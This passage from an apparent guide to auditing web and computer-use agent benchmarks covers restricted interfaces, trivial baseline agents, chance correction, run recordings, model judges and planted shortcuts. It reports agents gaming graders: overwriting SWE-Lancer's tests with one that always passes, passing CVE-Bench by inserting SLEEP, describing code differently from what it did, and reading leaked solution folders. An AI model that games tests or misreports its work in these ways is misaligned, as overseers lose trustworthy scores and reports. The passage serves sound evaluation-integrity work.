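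One of those three was the hard version of Maze Paint. Without code, GPT-5.6-Sol solved nine of the ten levels, using 47 to 84 tool calls per level, and ran out of time on the last. With code, it copied the board into a program, searched for a solution and replayed the resulting 18 to 44 swipes on each level. Most levels took three or four calls, and it finished all ten in 18 minutes. On this objective, then, the program mainly saved time.

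The three agents that did worse with code did so partly because they gave up on more episodes. So adding an action doesn't always raise a score, and an auditor can't assume that the most permissive interface gives an upper limit on scores.

The share of screen-only steps doesn't measure how much a score depends on code either. Kimi-k3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash both score 13 to 14 points lower without code, although Kimi-k3's share of screen-only steps was five times as large as DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's. A program counts as one step whether it replaces dozens of clicks or does something trivial. The only way to find out how much code contributes is to run the agent without it.

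Zhang and colleagues treat the GUI-only results as the measure of visual solving, which seems right. But the scores with code are still evidence of browser control. Although programs replaced some of the looking and planning, the agent still had to enter every move through the game's interface with the mouse and keyboard.

### Is it a fault to bypass the interface?

People who ask an assistant to plan a trip usually don't care whether it clicks any buttons. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites should offer agents typed actions, which are functions with named inputs and structured outputs. Its example for Google Maps takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. The function uses either the site's own API (a channel through which programs make requests) or a browser script that somebody maintains.

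They give three reasons for preferring this to clicking. The agent doesn't have to work out a fragile series of clicks every time. One call replaces many rounds of looking at the page and choosing a step. And a log of named operations with their inputs and outputs is easier to check than a log of clicks.

Jiang and colleagues built such functions for more than ten websites and report that all of their more than one hundred tasks succeeded. They compare two of these tasks in detail with a browser agent's attempts. In one, the user wanted hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance from a set of museums. The agent with typed actions wrote a short program that added up the distances. The browser agent entered the museums as stops on one route and used the length of that route, which looks plausible but is not the total the user asked for.

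The browser agent's clicks all worked in that example, but it did the wrong calculation. It might have done the right one if it had been able to write a short program. The example supports letting agents write programs at least as much as it supports letting them skip the web page.

*MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from phones. It has 139 tasks for Android apps, all of which an agent can complete through the screen. It also gives agents 88 direct commands, such as one that opens the shopping cart and one that goes straight to a product search. The paper calls these commands "shortcuts", but the benchmark openly permits them. No command completes a whole task. With the commands, the success rate of one agent, MobileAgentV2, rose from 35.2% to 63.3%. In its successful runs, it went from using 12% more steps than a person working through the screen to using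 31% fewer. The success rate of the best agent in the study rose from 52.6% to 68.3%.

The benefit depends on both the agent and the commands. ScaleCUA-32B, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, never used the commands, and its success rate fell from 23.1% to 21.6%. When the researchers removed the useful commands from 23 tasks and left irrelevant ones, the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fell by two thirds.

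Zhao and colleagues also compared their own commands with ones that agents had generated. Their own commands worked every time and raised a baseline agent's success rate from 43% to 52%. Replaying recordings of whole tasks worked only 10% of the time and lowered the agent's success rate to 34%. So direct commands are more reliable when people have built and tested them for the app, but not in every case.

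The opposing view is that a score presented as browser control has to come from browser control. This matters in practice because many tasks can't be done any other way. Jiang and colleagues themselves point out that public APIs often cover searching but not the steps that complete a task, and they expect agents to fall back on clicking when no typed action fits. Canceling a subscription, for example, may require a signed-in user to click through several pages. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues add that an agent working through the ordinary interface needs no special connection to each program, and that users can see what it is doing.

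Which side is right depends on the claim that the score is used to support. A company advertising MobileAgentV2 can fairly say that the agent completes 63% of these tasks with the commands installed, and banning the commands would understate how useful the product is. If the company claims that the agent can operate phone apps, the relevant figure is the 35% it scores without the commands, which is also the better guide to how it would do on an app for which nobody has written commands. Comparing its 63% with a rival's 35% doesn't show that it has a better model unless both agents used the same interface, because the same model produced both numbers in Zhao and colleagues' test.

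MiniWoB++ is an easier case because nobody needs the outcome of its tasks. A booked flight is useful however the agent booked it, but a slider set to 7 on a test page is useful only as evidence that the agent can set sliders. Setting it with a script doesn't provide that evidence, so the argument that users want the outcome has little force here. Even Jiang and colleagues don't ask for typed actions to count on existing tests. They say that current benchmarks "were not designed for this level of abstraction" and call for new ones.

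### A rule for choosing and disclosing an interface

An evaluator should first write down the claim, then remove every observation and action that would let the agent skip a step named in it. The other observations and actions can stay.

| Claim | Remove | Can stay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read a screen | DOM, accessibility tree, element coordinates, supplied strings | Any action that reveals nothing about the page |
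| The agent can operate the controls on a page | Code in the page, clicks on hidden elements, supplied strings | Accessibility tree, Tab key |
| The agent can find its way around a website | Direct URLs, site APIs, code that fetches pages | Links, menus, the site's own search |
| The agent can solve a puzzle by looking | Code, descriptions of the board | Mouse and keyboard |
| The assistant gets the job done | Anything that its users won't have | APIs, direct URLs, code |

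The accessibility tree can stay in the second row because blind people who use screen readers also operate websites through it. An agent that works this way is controlling the page, although its score isn't evidence of vision. The last row also covers desktop agents that finish a task from the terminal, as long as the real product will have a terminal.

The software has to enforce the restrictions, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In LongPuzzleBench's GUI-only setting, the general-purpose agents have a single tool that accepts clicks, keys and similar inputs but no code. The tool blocks the keys for browser shortcuts and developer tools, and any attempt to use another tool invalidates the run. In BrowserGym, an experimenter can supply a function that translates permitted actions into code and rejects everything else. Before the evaluation, the auditor should send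 a few forbidden actions and confirm that they fail. The same restrictions can later be used to repair a task in which an audit found a shortcut.

The framework's name alone doesn't identify the interface. BrowserGym suggests a set of actions for each benchmark (MiniWoB, for example, doesn't require opening new tabs), but using it is optional. An older copy of the Farama Foundation's documentation lists ready-made action sets named after the papers that used them, such as "liu18" and "humphreys22". These names are useful shorthand for what the agent can do, but they don't specify what it can see.

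A published score should therefore come with a list of everything in the observation and every permitted action. It should also state whether the agent received parsed strings, could open URLs, or could run code. An evaluator who makes two claims that need different interfaces has to run the agent once with each and should report both scores together.

For a claim about scrolling on scroll-text, the description could be as short as "screenshots only; mouse, wheel and keyboard; no supplied strings, address bar or code".

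## Running agents that ought to fail

An auditor can list suspected shortcuts by reading a page's code. The cheapest way to test some of them is to run trivial agents, which are too limited to do the task as intended, and see which pages they pass. Some of these agents need no language model, so an auditor can run them on every page before paying to run a real agent. If a trivial agent often passes a page, a better agent's pass on that page is weak evidence of skill.

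### Six agents to build

| Agent | How to build it | What frequent passes suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicker | Click random elements or points until the episode ends | The page offers few wrong choices |
| Do-nothing agent | Stop at once, or press Submit if the page has that button | The page sometimes starts in its goal state |
| Agent without the instruction | Blank out the instruction and keep the page | The page gives away the answer, or one answer is usually right |
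| Agent without the page | Keep the instruction and blank out the page | The agent can answer from memory, or the layout never changes |
| Fixed script | Record one successful episode and replay its actions in new ones | The content hardly varies |
| Text-only agent | Remove the screenshots | The markup describes what the agent is meant to see |

The random clicker, the do-nothing agent and the fixed script each take a few lines of code. The other three should use the same model as the agent under audit, because a weaker model might fail because it lacks ability rather than information.

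An agent that does nothing will run out of time and fail on most MiniWoB++ pages. An agent that immediately presses Submit is a more useful test because it would show whether a page such as use-slider or scroll-text-2 sometimes starts in its goal state.

To hide the instruction, the auditor also has to remove the parsed copy in the observation and any copy displayed on the page. If an agent passes without the instruction, the test isn't always at fault. In scroll-text, the requested word is always the last one, so an agent trained on that page could pass without reading the instruction. This is harmless if the page is meant to test scrolling.

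An agent that isn't shown the page could still answer BrowserGym's question about Einstein's birth year. It might also pass click-test-2 if button ONE always has the same reference number, because it can learn to click that number whenever the instruction mentions ONE.

The text-only agent's passes are easier to interpret than its failures. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take ten psychology experiments in a browser, then reran four of them without screenshots. Scores fell by 31% to 53%. The largest drop was on a task about the direction of moving dots, which the page's text doesn't describe. Losing sight of the dots can hardly explain that drop, because a single screenshot can't show motion. Scores also fell by 49% on a task about spotting phishing emails, although the text-only agents still received the emails in full. The researchers' simpler explanation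 is that the agents used the screenshots to find their way around the interface. If a text-only agent passed count-shape, that would therefore show that an agent can solve it without seeing the shapes, but a failure wouldn't prove that the page tests vision.

### How often chance succeeds

A page's floor is the success rate an agent can reach without the skill the page is meant to test. The click-test-2 page has two buttons, so picking one at random gives a floor of 50%.

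The floor depends on the interface. Suppose the random clicker picks points on the screen instead of elements, the two buttons together cover 5% of the page, and clicks elsewhere have no effect. With ten clicks, its chance of hitting a button is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the first button it hits is the right one half the time, so it succeeds about 20% of the time. The auditor should give the random clicker the same kinds of action and the same step limit as the agent under audit. Fernandez and colleagues point out such a mismatch in their own benchmark, where the random agent made 80 attempts at a game about combining elements while the models could make up to 200.

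A random agent scores almost zero on long tasks. Liu and colleagues estimate that its chance of earning any reward on their Alaska Airlines page is below 10⁻²⁰, because the page has over 200 elements and usually takes at least 11 actions. A fixed script could still earn partial credit there, which is enough to pass if any positive reward counts as success. A random agent's score of zero therefore rules out little besides success by random clicking.

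Trivial agents also need more episodes than real agents usually get. BrowserGym's standard setup runs five per task. On a page with a true floor of 20%, a random clicker fails all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the auditor would wrongly record a floor of zero. Random clicking takes little compute, so a few hundred episodes per page is reasonable. If the agent passes none of 300, its true success rate is probably below 1%.

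### A policy that ignores the page, and one that submits too early

Liu and colleagues built a weak agent for a different purpose. Their full system needed examples of success to learn from, and random exploration almost never produced any, so they extracted "workflows" from human demonstrations. A workflow is a sequence of loosely described steps, such as clicking an email's title, clicking Forward, typing an address into a text box and clicking Send. The weak agent, a simple program called the workflow policy, learned by trial and error which description to use at each step.

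If d is the demonstration that the policy is following, t the number of the step and z a possible description of that step, the policy chooses z with probability

π(z | d, t) ∝ exp(ψ), with one learned number ψ for each combination of z, d and t.

The formula does not include the state of the page. Once the policy has chosen a description, it picks at random among the actions that fit it.

The table shows success rates in percent for this policy, for a baseline that imitated demonstrations and then learned from reward, and for the full system, which learned from the workflow policy's successes.

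| Task page | Workflow policy | Baseline | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| click-checkboxes | 81 | 98 | 100 |
| click-checkboxes-large | 43 | 0 | 84 |
| click-checkboxes-soft | 34 | 51 | 94 |
| multi-orderings | 78 | 5 | 100 |
| multi-layouts | 9 | 99 | 100 |
| social-media | 2 | 15 | 100 |
| email-inbox | 3 | 43 | 99 |

Liu and colleagues call the policy "environment-blind", but only its choice of steps ignores the page. To carry out a step, such as typing a value into the box near a certain label, the program has to find that label on the page, and it takes the value from the instruction. The 78% pass rate on multi-orderings, a form whose fields change order, therefore means that matching labels is enough and that the agent rarely has to adjust its plan to what it finds. It doesn't mean that a script that never reads the page could fill in the form. On multi-layouts, where the form's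 whole design varies, the same approach passes only 9% of episodes.

An auditor can read the first column as a measure of how much planning each page requires. Click-checkboxes requires little, so a high score there is evidence that an agent can match labels and click, but not that it can react to a changing page. Social-media and email-inbox test that second ability better.

The baseline's 0% on click-checkboxes-large has a different cause. Liu and colleagues found that the agent tended to press Submit before checking all the boxes. They think this is because every demonstration included a click on Submit, while the boxes to check varied. The agent also sometimes got stuck checking and unchecking the same box.

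An agent that presses Submit immediately can pass some episodes of click-checkboxes, which requires selecting between zero and six boxes. If the script draws each number with equal probability, one episode in seven requires no boxes, and the agent has a success rate of 14%. The same agent never passes click-checkboxes-large, which always requires at least five boxes. A third version, click-checkboxes-transfer, uses zero to three boxes in training. If those numbers are also equally likely, an immediate Submit would earn the reward in a quarter of the training episodes.

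Recent models also stop too early. Fernandez and colleagues ran four inexpensive models on their experiments for a total of 400 sessions, and 233 sessions failed at least one check for proper completion. In 191 of those, the model declared the task finished while the experiment was still running. The random agent, which pressed a valid key on every trial, finished every time. Points for completion make up about half of its average score of 31.3 out of 100. Qwen3-VL, one of the four models, averaged only 26.4 because it abandoned so many sessions. A benchmark that gives credit for reaching the end therefore needs a random agent's score beside the models' scores, or readers may credit an agent with skill when it only kept going until the end.

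### Correcting for chance

Suppose a page offers five answers, so a random guess passes 20% of the time, and an agent passes 92% of its episodes. Some of those passes were probably lucky. To estimate how many, assume that in each episode the agent either knows what to do and passes, or doesn't know and guesses, passing with probability c. If it knows in a share k of episodes, its observed success rate is

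p = k + (1 − k)c.

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (p − c) / (1 − c).

With p = 0.92 and c = 0.20, the corrected score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The correction is small because an agent that solves most tasks rarely has to guess. At p = 0.60, the corrected score is 0.50.

Real agents don't always fit the assumption. The next table shows an agent that has the answer in exactly half the episodes, with different behaviors in the other half.

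| When it doesn't know, the agent | Observed rate | Corrected score | True share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all five answers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rules out three answers and guesses between two | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Gives up, or always falls for a wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

An agent with partial knowledge gets too much credit, although ruling out three wrong answers arguably deserves some. An agent that gives up is penalized for guesses it never made. The recordings can help, since they show whether the agent tends to guess or stop when it is stuck.

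The corrected score is negative when an agent scores below the random agent. In one of Fernandez and colleagues' tasks, the player gathers rewards from a patch and has to decide when to move on. All four models averaged between 24.9 and 30.2 out of 100, below the random agent's 32.6. They almost never left a patch, so they made the best choice less often than chance would. A negative score means the agent has a consistent wrong strategy, so the auditor should report it instead of rounding it up to zero. The scores on this benchmark combine several measures, so the formula for pass rates doesn't strictly apply, and Fernandez and colleagues print the random agent's score beside the others.

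The auditor has to correct each page's score before averaging. If an agent scores 0.5 on a page with a floor of 0.5, and 0.9 on a page with a floor of zero, the corrected scores are 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45. Correcting the averages instead (0.7 observed, with a floor of 0.25) gives 0.60, which is too high. If a page's floor is 1, as it probably is on click-test for an agent that clicks random elements, the formula divides by zero. Skill can't be told from chance on such a page, so the auditor should leave it out of the corrected average.

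Subtracting lucky guesses is only part of a full corrected score, which also has to account for shortcuts.

### Passing by doing nothing, or by saying everything

The best-known result from a trivial agent comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on airline and retail requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The checker compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never responds can also pass if the task requires no text.

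Zhu and colleagues ran two trivial agents on it:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns immediately without doing anything | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

The agent that outputs everything also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes every task the do-nothing agent passes, plus those where the required text appears somewhere in the data. These extra tasks make up 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. An agent that lists every answer would be a useful seventh trivial agent wherever a checker searches for a string in a longer reply.

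An agent that did nothing passed more of the airline tasks than one based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. In his slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu gives the same 35% for a different model, o3-mini-high.

The do-nothing agent looks even better on a stricter measure that τ-bench also reports to reward reliability, the share of tasks an agent passes in every one of k attempts. An agent with an independent 70% chance of passing each attempt at a task passes all four attempts on only 24% of tasks. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it stays at 38% for any k.

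The formula for guessing doesn't work here because an agent that doesn't know the refund rules won't necessarily stay silent. It may grant the refund and fail a task it would have passed by staying silent. The formula would give the GPT-4o agent a corrected score of (0.35 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about −5%, which makes no sense as a measure of what the agent knows. The 38% is a fixed set of tasks that any agent can pass by staying silent, so it makes more sense to score those tasks separately from the rest.

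*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on how scoring and the software around a model affect results, repeats the test with recorded runs and no calls to a model. It reports that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues' 6.0% would be about seven tasks, but the task files may have changed between the two tests. When one database change in a passing recorded run was corrupted, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer in a required reply also scored 0. The checker can therefore catch a specific mistake in a task that requires a change or an answer, and still pass an empty run where the task requires neither.

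Damaging a successful run in this way is a good test for MiniWoB++ too. An auditor can replay a correct form submission with one field changed and confirm that it fails. Running something that ought to pass, such as a script with the correct solution, is equally important. Without that check, a broken checker that rejects every run would look perfect because all the trivial agents would score zero.

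Zhu and colleagues included these ideas in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The task-validity items include an automatic solver that can complete every task, and the reporting items include the results of trivial agents. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found faults in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven. Only GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, included trivial-agent results, in the form of a plain search engine's score. Researchers have also tested a search engine on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. On WebArena, Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of tasks, partly because some questions there have no answer and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply.

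These results have already led to changes. According to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* repository, a patch to τ-bench stops the do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%. Scores from before and after that patch aren't directly comparable. Fernandez and colleagues used an early run of their random agent to find checks that were too easy to pass. They tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. In the published version, the random agent passes each behavioral check in fewer than half of its sessions.

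### Shortcuts that take skill

A trivial agent can reveal only shortcuts that it finds by chance or that the auditor already suspected and wrote a script for. A score of zero is therefore easy to overinterpret, as Zhu and colleagues' own example of good reporting shows. It uses BIRD, a benchmark on which agents turn questions into database queries. The do-nothing agent scores 0%, which they describe as "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation." But they also report that 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 were wrong. The do-nothing agent can't detect these errors, because an empty answer fails whether the reference query is right or wrong.

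SWE-Lancer, which credits agents with notional fees for freelance programming jobs, has a much larger loophole. Its tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can list the archive's contents and overwrite files without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. A random or idle agent would never find this scorer exploit, but a capable programmer might notice it within minutes.

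An auditor who suspects a flaw after reading a benchmark's code can sometimes write a new trivial agent to test it. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, detected one kind of database attack by looking for the command SLEEP in a log, whether or not the command had run. A script that puts SLEEP anywhere in a query would pass, but the auditor has to know about the check to write that script. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

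Most of the suspected shortcuts on MiniWoB++ take some skill. A random clicker will almost never copy the last word from scroll-text's element list or type the right date into choose-date's field, so it could score near zero on both tasks even if the shortcuts work.

For these pages, the auditor can restrict what a capable agent can do instead of using a weaker agent. On scroll-text, the auditor can block the mouse wheel, the scroll bar and every key that moves the text, and leave the rest of the interface alone. If the agent still passes, it doesn't need to scroll. On choose-date, the auditor can disable the calendar's arrows and see whether the agent still enters dates in other months.

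Passing this test shows that a shortcut is open and that the agent can take it when it has no other choice. Only recordings of the agent's normal runs can show how often it takes the shortcut when scrolling is available. A failure is hard to interpret because the agent may keep trying to scroll until it runs out of steps, without looking for another way.

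## Finding shortcuts in recorded runs

Trivial agents and blocked controls show whether a page has a shortcut. To find out whether a capable agent took it, the auditor must review recordings of the agent's normal runs, mainly the ones that passed, because a shortcut always ends in a pass. The auditor must decide what to record before the agent runs, so that the recordings contain the necessary evidence.

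### What to record

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how much screenshots matter by having two AI models judge 150 recorded runs with and without them. Without the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of runs that the models thought the benchmark had wrongly failed fell from 14 to 8 for one and from 10 to 6 for the other.

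A MiniWoB++ recording should contain at least the following:

| What to save | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The observation exactly as the agent received it | Whether scroll-text's last word was already in the element list |
| A screenshot before and after each action | Whether the last line had come into view |
| The agent's commands | Whether the agent asked to scroll |
| The input events in the browser | Whether a slider moved because of a drag, a key or a script |
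| Scroll positions and field values after each step | When the page reached its goal state |
| The raw reward and the page's version | Which checker ran and what it returned |

The auditor needs both the commands and the events because they can differ. When an agent clicks an element by number, BrowserGym carries out the click through Playwright, a browser-automation library that first scrolls the element into view if necessary, so the event log can include scrolling that the agent didn't request. Browsers also mark events created by a script in the page, so the log can expose a click that the agent faked with code, even when this isn't clear from the commands. The auditor should store the log outside the page, where such an agent can't edit it.

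The agent's written reasoning is also worth saving, since an agent may write that it can already see the last word and doesn't need to scroll, though it can also take a shortcut without mentioning it.

### A rule for each page

The rule for a page is a working version of the function K, which is 1 if the agent performed the intended interaction and 0 if it did not. Most rules can be short:

| Task page | Flag a pass if |
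|---|---|
| scroll-text | The agent entered the last word before the last line had come into view |
| choose-date | The date in the field changed without a click on a day in the calendar |
| use-slider, as a test of dragging | The value changed without a press, a movement and a release on the handle |
| click-collapsible-2 | The agent opens the right section first in nearly every episode |
| count-shape, as a test of vision | No rule based on events works |

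The rule for scroll-text checks what was visible instead of counting turns of the mouse wheel, because a wheel count would wrongly flag an agent that dragged the scroll bar or pressed a key to jump to the end. The rule can still miss a shortcut, because an agent may read the word in the element list, scroll anyway and then type it. The recording would then show that the agent can scroll, but not that it had to.

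Checking click-collapsible-2 for shortcuts takes several episodes, because an agent without a shortcut sometimes opens the right section first by luck. With four sections, this happens a quarter of the time, but five times in a row only about once in a thousand. A long streak therefore suggests that the agent located the link before opening any section.

On count-shape, an agent that looks at the picture and one that counts tags in the DOM both click once on the right number. Their recorded events are identical, so the auditor has to change the interface or the page to tell them apart.

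Before using a rule, the auditor should record three runs by hand: one with the intended steps, one with the shortcut and one with a valid alternative. The rule should flag only the shortcut run.

The rules also have to cover episodes that end abnormally. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of a phone agent on MobileMiniWoB++, an Android port of 92 MiniWoB++ tasks. An agent can leave or restart the app that displays the task, so that no reward arrives. The original software reports an error in this case. Favreau and colleagues instead count the episode as a failure if the phone is still responding and either the app has restarted or the agent did something that leaves it. If the emulator crashes, they rerun the episode. This division is sensible because discarding every episode without a reward would raise the score of an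 agent that breaks pages.

Their rule applied to only one episode, but they also counted any fractional reward as a failure, which affected 8 to 12 of the 184 episodes for each version of the agent. Of those episodes, the ones with a positive reward would have passed under EvalScope's rule.

### When to use a model as judge

A model judge is a language model that reads the recording and gives a verdict. It is useful when applying a rule would require interpretation, such as deciding whether an unusual route is a valid alternative, or when there are too many tasks to write a rule for each.

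The auditor has to prompt the judge to check how the agent reached the goal, because many existing judges only predict whether the agent succeeded, and a run that used a shortcut did reach the goal state. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that sees only the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. But about 23,000 of its 53,000 training examples came from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, where the benchmark's own checks supplied the labels. A judge trained on a checker's labels will probably also accept the shortcuts that the checker accepts.

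Model judges can do well when they are asked how an agent reached its result and the case is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting agents that cheat on programming problems, such as by writing the expected test answers into their code. It found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three frontier models to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. The models passed 4,848 times, and a judge marked 75% of those passes as hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with at least one marked hack by hand and found no false positives. They don't describe a similar check for hacks the judge missed. The 75% figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat on their own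 initiative, because these agents were told to.

Borderline runs are harder to judge. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used two model judges to decide whether agents had exploited flaws in machine-learning tasks. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of the runs. People then labeled 25 runs, most of them difficult, and each judge matched the human label on only 19. The two judges agreed on 23 of the 25, but the human label differed from theirs on 5 of those 23.

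An evaluator can't avoid these problems by going back to fixed rules for everything. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues built AgentRewardBench (2025) to test how reliable automatic evaluators of web agents are. As Dong and colleagues summarize it, rule-based checkers often mark many successful runs as failures. Model judges have other faults, such as a bias toward long answers or output from the same model. Neither kind can serve as the reference for the other, so both have to be compared with human labels.

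A judge's instructions should state the page's intended interaction, require the judge to identify the step where the agent performed or skipped it, and allow the answer "unclear". Using judges from two developers exposes some errors. In Prasad and colleagues' study, neither judge was significantly more lenient toward agents from its own developer.

### Human review, and an audit of 150 failures

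Dong and colleagues' audit is a good example of how to combine judges with human review. They collected 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labeled each run, using the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. The labels were genuine failure, success the checker had rejected, broken task, and unclear. For genuine failures, the models also gave the cause.

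The models agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts but much less often on the causes. They disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people reviewed all 74, plus 30 randomly chosen runs on which the models agreed. Neither group saw the other's labels or the models'. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements, and the 46 runs that nobody reviewed kept the models' agreed label.

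The random sample of 30 is important because two models can make the same mistake. Reviewing only their disagreements would never reveal it.

The table shows the final labels. "Wrong" counts the rejected successes and the broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong | Rejected successes | Broken tasks | Unclear | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 57 | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
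| WebArena (copies of realistic sites) | 23 | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena (sites where images matter) | 23 | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

An agent's run can fail because of problems with the checker, the task or the websites. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed because its answer didn't match the expected text. OSWorld's checkers also rejected valid alternatives, and one of its tasks was about the battery on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, agents ran into dead search engines and captchas.

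Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate of 15.3% runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and WorkArena's zero errors out of 24 are compatible with a true error rate of over 10%. The result also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the two models and the two human groups.

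Dong and colleagues sampled only runs scored as failures, so none of the 150 runs they audited could contain a false pass, such as a successful shortcut. Correcting a benchmark's scores with these results alone could only raise them, even if most of the passes were shortcuts. Dong and colleagues say that an audit of passes remains to be done.

The same procedure would work for passing runs, with different labels: intended interaction, valid alternative, shortcut, scorer exploit, lucky guess and unclear. An auditor should also leave room for runs that fit none of these. When Favreau and colleagues sorted 105 failures of an early version of their phone agent, 62 fitted none of the six types they had expected, and two of those types never occurred. Their two model judges gave different labels to 36 of the 105 failures, and one author chose the labels for those.

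Reviewers need to compare what the agent claims with what it did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming runs in which an automatic grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model's explanations were so reasonable that the grader seemed wrong. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described, and the grader was right.

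Of the 122 genuine failures, 36 came from repeating an action that had no effect, the most common cause. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues suggest finding such runs with a simple program that looks for repeated actions and unchanged screens, which would leave the judges and reviewers more time for difficult cases. They haven't tested such a program, and they warn that it could misread a page that is still loading. Animated pages in MiniWoB++ could cause the same problem.

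### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a judge flags 15% of an agent's passes as shortcuts, the true share may be higher or lower, because the judge wrongly flags some passes and misses some shortcuts. Doctors face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real shortcuts that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of honest passes that it leaves alone. If θ is the true share of shortcuts among the passes, the flagged share f is

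f = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first part counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, this is

(0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75 ≈ 0.13.

So about 13% of the passes used a shortcut. In 1,000 passes, the judge catches about 107 of the 133 shortcuts and misses about 26. It also wrongly flags about 43 of the 867 honest passes, for a total of 150 flags. The corrected rate is close to the flagged rate of 15% only because the missed shortcuts and false flags nearly cancel out. More than a quarter of the flags are wrong, so an auditor shouldn't treat any one flag as proof.

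When shortcuts are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. If the auditor estimated the 0.95 from 100 honest passes, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98, and that uncertainty alone means the share of shortcuts could be anywhere from 6% to 17%. If the specificity were 0.85, false flags could account for all 150.

Reading every flagged run by hand removes most of this uncertainty. In the example, the reviewer would confirm about 107 of the 150 flags. Dividing 107 by the sensitivity of 0.80 again gives about 133 shortcuts, and this estimate doesn't depend on the judge's specificity. The auditor still has to estimate sensitivity, which requires a random sample of the passes that the judge didn't flag.

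The two error rates must come from runs like the ones under audit. The 19 out of 25 in Prasad and colleagues' human check would be a poor estimate of a judge's general accuracy, because they had concentrated on difficult cases. A judge's accuracy may also vary between pages. The two judges agreed on about 97% of runs for two of the study's three task types, but on 86% for the third, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. An auditor should therefore estimate the error rates separately for groups of similar pages.

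### Planting shortcuts on purpose

Judges are necessary because it is often unclear what counts as a shortcut and whether the agent took it. If the auditor builds the shortcut into the task, software can sometimes detect its use directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text-based games, in which the software records whether an agent opens a hidden file that contains the solution.

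*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) then applied it to 89 command-line and programming tasks, rather than browser tasks. The researchers added a folder called "admin" to each task, containing the reference solution and the tests, as if somebody had left them there by accident. The operating system logged every access to these files. Five agents tried each task under five conditions, from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

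| Agent's model | No warning | Told to avoid hacks | Told of a possible leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
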